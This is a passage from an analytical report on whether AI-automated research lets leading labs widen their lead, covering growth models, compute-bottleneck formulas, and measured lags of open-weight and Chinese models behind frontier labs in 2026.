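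The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on a guess about how quickly advances spread. Sytsma starts from an estimate by Eth and Davidson, in a study from Forethought, that software progress doubles effective compute about every six months and that automated research could make this three to six times as fast. For a fourfold speedup, the extra growth is about 4.2 a year on the logarithmic scale the model uses. Sytsma then assumes that half of this progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's advantage remains after others have copied what they can:

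4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = about 0.5

If only a twentieth remained, the result would be about 0.1. Sytsma picked a quarter for simplicity, not from a measurement.

The cause of a lead also affects whether a follower can still stop it. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower restricts the leader's chips and slows its research once the leader is five times as rich. Among runs that would otherwise have ended in a 100-fold gap, strong measures prevented that gap in 93% of those without self-reinforcing technology but only 12% of those with it.

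The model leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI, and its settings stay the same for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, some leads that grow without limit in the model would instead level off at a very large size. AI labs seem likely to catch up faster when they are further behind, because they have more to copy. Labs can also hire one another's staff and buy one another's products more easily than hostile countries can, so d is probably higher between labs than between Sytsma's economies.

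### Why experts disagree about feedback

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a private workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for researchers from leading labs, government, universities and civil society. Most participants expected labs to use AI for more and more of their research. They broadly agreed that runaway progress is possible but strongly disagreed about how likely it is.

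Toner and colleagues describe four accounts of how fast AI could progress. The accounts don't cover the distance between labs, so the last column of the table applies them to the simple model.

| Account | What happens as AI does more research | Likely effect on a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | The boost to research grows from perhaps 20% to 10x, 100x and 1,000x as AI overcomes each bottleneck | b rises and may overtake d |
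| Fizzle | AI does most of the research, but its discoveries are too small to keep progress compounding | b falls and followers catch up |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, while the tasks that people still do limit the total | b levels off |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do | b is limited, and skilled staff remain a large part of any lead |

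Each side can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. In 2025, for example, models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general ability, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software around the model and predict rapid improvement once someone fixed it.

The two sides also interpret evidence of fast progress differently. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, one side expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The other side thinks labs have automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so fast progress on those only means researchers reach the hard ones sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that more data on automation may not settle the dispute, and that it could be hard to rule out an explosion in advance.

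The workshop report suggests some signs to watch for. If researchers keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over their old tasks, that supports the expanding-pie account. If a lab keeps its best model private for longer, it probably finds the model valuable for research, and followers go without that help in the meantime. Leading labs can also train models on records of their own research. Followers cannot download those records, so this could raise b in a way that filtering web pages does not.

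Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Regular figures for the first and third would help outsiders estimate b and s. None of them would show how quickly Anthropic's discoveries reach other developers, which is just as important for the size of its lead.

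### Whether scarce compute limits software progress

AI can supply more research labour, but researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI and Forethought have both studied whether this limit would prevent runaway software progress. Much of the argument is about how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

In Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used to estimate Anthropic's research speed, more labour always helps even with a fixed number of chips, though by less and less. A more general formula allows compute to be harder to replace:

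speed of research = (0.55 × labour^r + 0.45 × compute^r)^(1/r)

As r approaches 0, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. As r falls further below 0, extra labour achieves less without extra chips. The table keeps compute fixed, and its values of r are only illustrative.

| Increase in research labour | Greenblatt's formula | r = −0.25 | r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 3.0x | 2.0x |
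| 100x | 12.6x | 6.6x | 2.2x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 24x | 2.2x |

The three columns are almost the same at 2.5x, Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's researchers, even though one has no limit and another can never exceed 2.2x. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3x to 3x. That range is too wide to distinguish between the columns. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, but a limit could be close without showing up in the figures.

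The strongest argument for a limit is that the value of some improvements shows only in large training runs. For example, a lab that tested the Transformer only on small models would have badly underestimated it. If many important discoveries also require large runs, even a million automated researchers would have to wait for a few large experiments. OpenAI's researchers already have more experiments waiting than their chips can run.

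The best reply from Forethought's side is that software progress lets a lab get more useful evidence from the same number of chips. Suppose a lab has enough chips to train 100 test models of a certain ability. If a discovery halves the compute each one needs, the same chips can train 200. Better researchers, human or AI, can also choose more informative experiments, stop failures early and learn more from small models.

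The reply works well for tests at a fixed level of ability. It is weaker for tests at the frontier, because labs tend to use savings to train stronger models rather than to train the old ones more cheaply. So a lab that has room for only one full-scale test run may still be limited to one after its methods improve.

The two sides therefore disagree about r and about how large an experiment must be to give a reliable result. They also disagree about whether new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. This depends on the returns to research effort, and existing estimates of those returns support both answers. If the returns are low, progress could slow even with unlimited chips.

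Compute may already explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR's figures suggest. METR looked at training compute, but labs also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli estimates that counting this increase lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below half.

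In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both research labour and compute doubles the speed of research, with the extra labour contributing a factor of about 1.46 and the extra compute about 1.37. An observer who overlooked the added chips would credit AI with the whole speedup. One could still call AI the underlying cause, since it made the extra chips worth using. But a follower that rented an equally good model would get only the 1.46x from labour, not the 1.37x from compute.

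A limit on software progress would not necessarily reduce a leading lab's lead. It would lower b, but it would also make chips more valuable, and leading labs have more of them. In the last column of the table, if two labs both have practically unlimited AI labour, the speed of their research is proportional to their compute, so a lab with ten times the chips makes progress ten times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, its research would be only 2.8 times as fast.

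Several observers expect the leading labs' compute advantage to grow. *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026) introduces a podcast discussion of how Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable AI compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. The two speakers could not determine whether anything would counter this concentration. According to Hutcheson's Epoch AI case study, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, money is unlikely to be Anthropic's immediate obstacle. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments when it filed.

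Most of this advantage probably lies in experiments and in serving customers, as final training runs can be fairly modest. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. That limit is about 2.6 times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Another user replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest could have used more. Still, a follower that knew all of Anthropic's methods could train a model like most of these without a record-sized cluster. Paying for all the experiments that led to those methods would be much harder.

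## How far followers trail, and what explains it

Outsiders can't see how efficiently a lab trains its models, but they can test the models it releases. In most 2026 tests, the best open-weight and Chinese models are three to eight months behind the best public models. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

### Estimates of the lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far open models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026. He uses the Progress Index, on which the testing company Artificial Analysis scores models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the first day a public closed model had an equal or higher score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

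The same method shows no steady trend since 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Epoch AI measures how far open models trail closed ones using its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and averages the lag over every day of a period. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months, counting an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better. If the open model must score higher, the average is six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the two-month difference between the two definitions of catching up, so it is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

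CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

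In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on cybersecurity alone. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai).

| Source | Follower | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
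| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 6 months |

Some analysts think the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. They report that this time halves with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. But open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests. Their method also measures the lag behind each era's first closed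 model, even though other closed models had since overtaken it.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag of open models on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on that date. The title was partly a joke, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's measure still showed a lag of 93 days.

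### Public and private tests

Followers appear closer to the leaders on tests they can prepare for. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were unpublished. It scored 96% on a set of competition maths problems, close to GPT-5.5's 99%. On a private test of converting programs from one language to another, it scored 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

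Zhipu said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that no model could have seen in training. *How far behind are open models* reports a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

The gap also depends on how difficult the tasks are. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's main index the day after its announcement in July, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit a software flaw. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in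 none.

Much of the work in AI research is new and hard to score, so a follower's model that matches the leading model of a few months earlier on a public index may still be less useful for research.

### Why months, points and prices disagree

A lag in months depends on both the score gap and how fast the leaders have been improving:

lag ≈ score gap / leaders' recent rate of improvement

On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on the Progress Index, 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind at 337, and Ergo was 45 points behind at 323. Kimi trailed by about half as much time as Ergo but by more than two-thirds as many points, because the leaders had improved faster in the previous three months than in the three before.

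The score gap and the lag also change at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November. Five days later, Fable 5.2 raised the top score, which immediately widened the score gap but not the lag. The lag then grew by a day every day, to 93, although Kimi's score stayed the same.

Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between US and Chinese models, from Stanford University's AI Index. That was in April, the month CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The AI Index and CAISI figures are compatible, because leading models can be months apart and still score similarly, especially on tests where most of them do well. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, using other tests, found a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June.

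A follower can be ahead on cost. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the leader on one index, at 60% of the price. If a leading lab releases a stronger and more expensive model, followers fall further behind on score but become relatively cheaper.

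### What falling costs mean for a follower

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate excludes training costs. Some costs have fallen even faster. Answering questions from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

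Suppose a leader is the first to offer a certain ability, at $13 a task. At the average rate, the same ability costs $1 a year later. A follower one year behind enters the market at about that price, and it has to compete with the leader's own smaller models, which have also become cheaper. The leader has had a year of selling at prices the follower will never get. With a shorter lag, the price falls less before the follower arrives:

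| Follower's lag | Fall in price before it arrives |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.4-fold |
| 8 months | 5.5-fold |
| 12 months | 13-fold |

The same fall in costs helps a follower that buys AI for its own research. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day in 2026. If agent work gets cheaper as fast as benchmark questions, a follower could buy the same work for about $46 a day in 2027. By then, OpenAI's researchers would presumably be using something better. Falling costs therefore let a follower cheaply do what the leaders could do a year ago, but don't help with work that only the newest models can do.

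### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI outspent them by even more. Given this difference in spending, a lag of only a few months needs explaining.

Part of the explanation is that matching a model takes less compute than building it first. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure it calls speculative, and that V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, about a seventh as many. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, eight months of progress would cut it by half. DeepSeek then needed a further reduction of a little over threefold, unless the estimate for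 GPT-5 is too high or progress was faster than assumed.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three possible sources of such savings. First, a lab with little compute could invent better methods. It has a strong reason to try risky ideas that could save compute, as DeepSeek has done, and it loses less from a failed experiment than a leader loses from a failed run. But leading labs can test more ideas, and some improvements help more in large runs. Leading labs also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

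A follower could also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But the leaders can copy published methods too. And even a follower that fully understood a new model on release day would still need to train its own, which the essay assumes would take three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's measured lag is already about that long, so the best followers may have little room left to catch up on public tests by copying faster.

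Distillation looks like the most useful of the three, because it most helps the lab with the weaker model. Epoch AI guesses that it could cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, enough to cover DeepSeek's missing factor of three, though that doesn't show DeepSeek got its saving this way. The evidence for "several-fold" is also thin. Olmo 3, one example, needed a sixth as many tokens as comparable open models, but its pipeline included many improvements besides distillation.

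According to the essay, these methods together probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. The essay also includes a weak guess that the overall difference in compute hasn't changed much, which would explain why the lag hasn't either. American labs are now building much larger data centres, while export controls limit what Chinese labs can buy, so both the difference and the lag could grow.

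### Models the labs have not released

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Leading labs often finish a model well before they release it, and they use it in the meantime, as OpenAI did when it programmed Jalapeño. The lag between what labs can use themselves is:

internal lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5. If a leader holds back a model for that long and a follower holds back its own for 30 days, a public lag of 93 days would mean an internal lag of 177 days, or nearly six months instead of three.

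But labs have delayed releases for years. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If delays haven't grown, public tests understate the gap by roughly the same amount each year and still show the trend correctly. If labs began to keep their best models private for longer, the tests would miss a growing lead. Epoch AI also warns that its four-month estimate may be too low because it can include only models with enough public test results.

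### Changes at the top in 2026

No single lab has stayed ahead. The table tracks the highest score on Epoch AI's index until April. The June result comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the October result from *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and the December result from Raschka.

| Date in 2026 | Top model | Company | Index and score |
|---|---|---|---|
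| 1 January | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 154.2 |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 155.9 |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Epoch AI, 156.6 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 157.7 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 159.4 |
| 17 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 60 |
| 23 October | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic and OpenAI | Epoch AI, 169 each |
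| 3 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 368 |

Some of these changes may be noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.3 Codex by less than a point, well within the index's margin of error. Even so, the top labs have been close together for a long time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

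Frequent changes in which lab has the top model limit how far ahead any one lab can be. If the leading lab released a model every two months and its nearest rival were three months behind, the rival would never take the lead, because the leader would replace each model before the rival could match it. If a rival does take the lead, its lag must be shorter than the time between the leader's releases, at least for public models.

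Google's results over the year also suggest that a lead doesn't always grow. Google led in February, then fell well behind. In early September its latest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, barely higher than its February model. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points below the leaders. If better models sped up research enough to make every lead grow, Google should have kept falling behind. But Google has vast computing resources, so its recovery doesn't show that a smaller lab could do the same.

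All the companies in the table are American, and Epoch AI reports that every developer that has led its index since 2023 is too. So the leading labs as a group could pull away from followers while still overtaking one another.

### Separating the causes

Observers broadly agree on what holds followers back. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* cites export controls and a shortage of capital. Anthropic also says compute is the constraint on Chinese labs, and that they have stayed close by exploiting gaps in export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation.

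*Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, gives more credit to open research. It argues that Chinese labs stay near the front with less compute because they publish their models and build on one another's work, and that some of their training methods are now standard across the industry. Published work can reduce followers' lag even though leading labs read it too, because a lab with few chips saves more by not repeating experiments.

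The effect of staff moves is harder to assess. Researchers carry methods from leading labs to followers, but many move the other way for higher pay. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. That could help Chinese labs keep good researchers, but the figure covers scholars in general and doesn't show how many would have joined a leading lab.

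None of this research isolates the effect of labs using their own models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls this use a "wildcard" whose effect in April 2026 was perhaps noticeable but not decisive. METR's study of Anthropic comes closest, but it estimates how much AI sped up the company, not how much that widened its lead over followers.

The measured gaps put some limit on the size of the effect. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower, and AI then doubles the leader's pace while the follower's stays the same. After six months, the follower would need ten months at the old pace to reach the leader's current level. An initial gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index would have grown to about 20, but the lag in calendar time would have grown only from four months to five, because the leader made the extra progress so quickly. A runaway lead would therefore show up in the score gap sooner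 than in the lag.

The gap had not measurably grown by September. Epoch AI's average gap for January to May was 8 points, and Mozilla put the gap at 5 points on 1 September. Either AI had not given the leaders a large advantage, or something hid it. Followers may also have sped up, by using rented or open models in their own research or by training on the leaders' outputs. The leaders' extra progress may also have been in unreleased models, or in abilities that public tests measure poorly.

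More data of the same kind won't settle what explains the gap, because the possible causes occur together. The labs with the best models also have the most chips, the highest pay and the most secrets, and an increase in any of these would widen the gap in much the same way.

A lab could isolate the effect by giving teams similar research projects and randomly assigning each team either its newest private model or the best model a follower could use. Every team would get the same number of chips. The difference in the compute multipliers they found would show how much the private model adds. A few months might be enough for work on kernels and data, though large training runs would take longer.

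Comparing whole labs would require figures that no lab publishes in full. One is the compute needed to reach a fixed score, which Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking. Comparing this figure for a leader and a follower over the same period would show whose methods had improved faster. Figures for each lab's research staff, experiment compute and use of AI models would help show how much of the difference came from chips or people.
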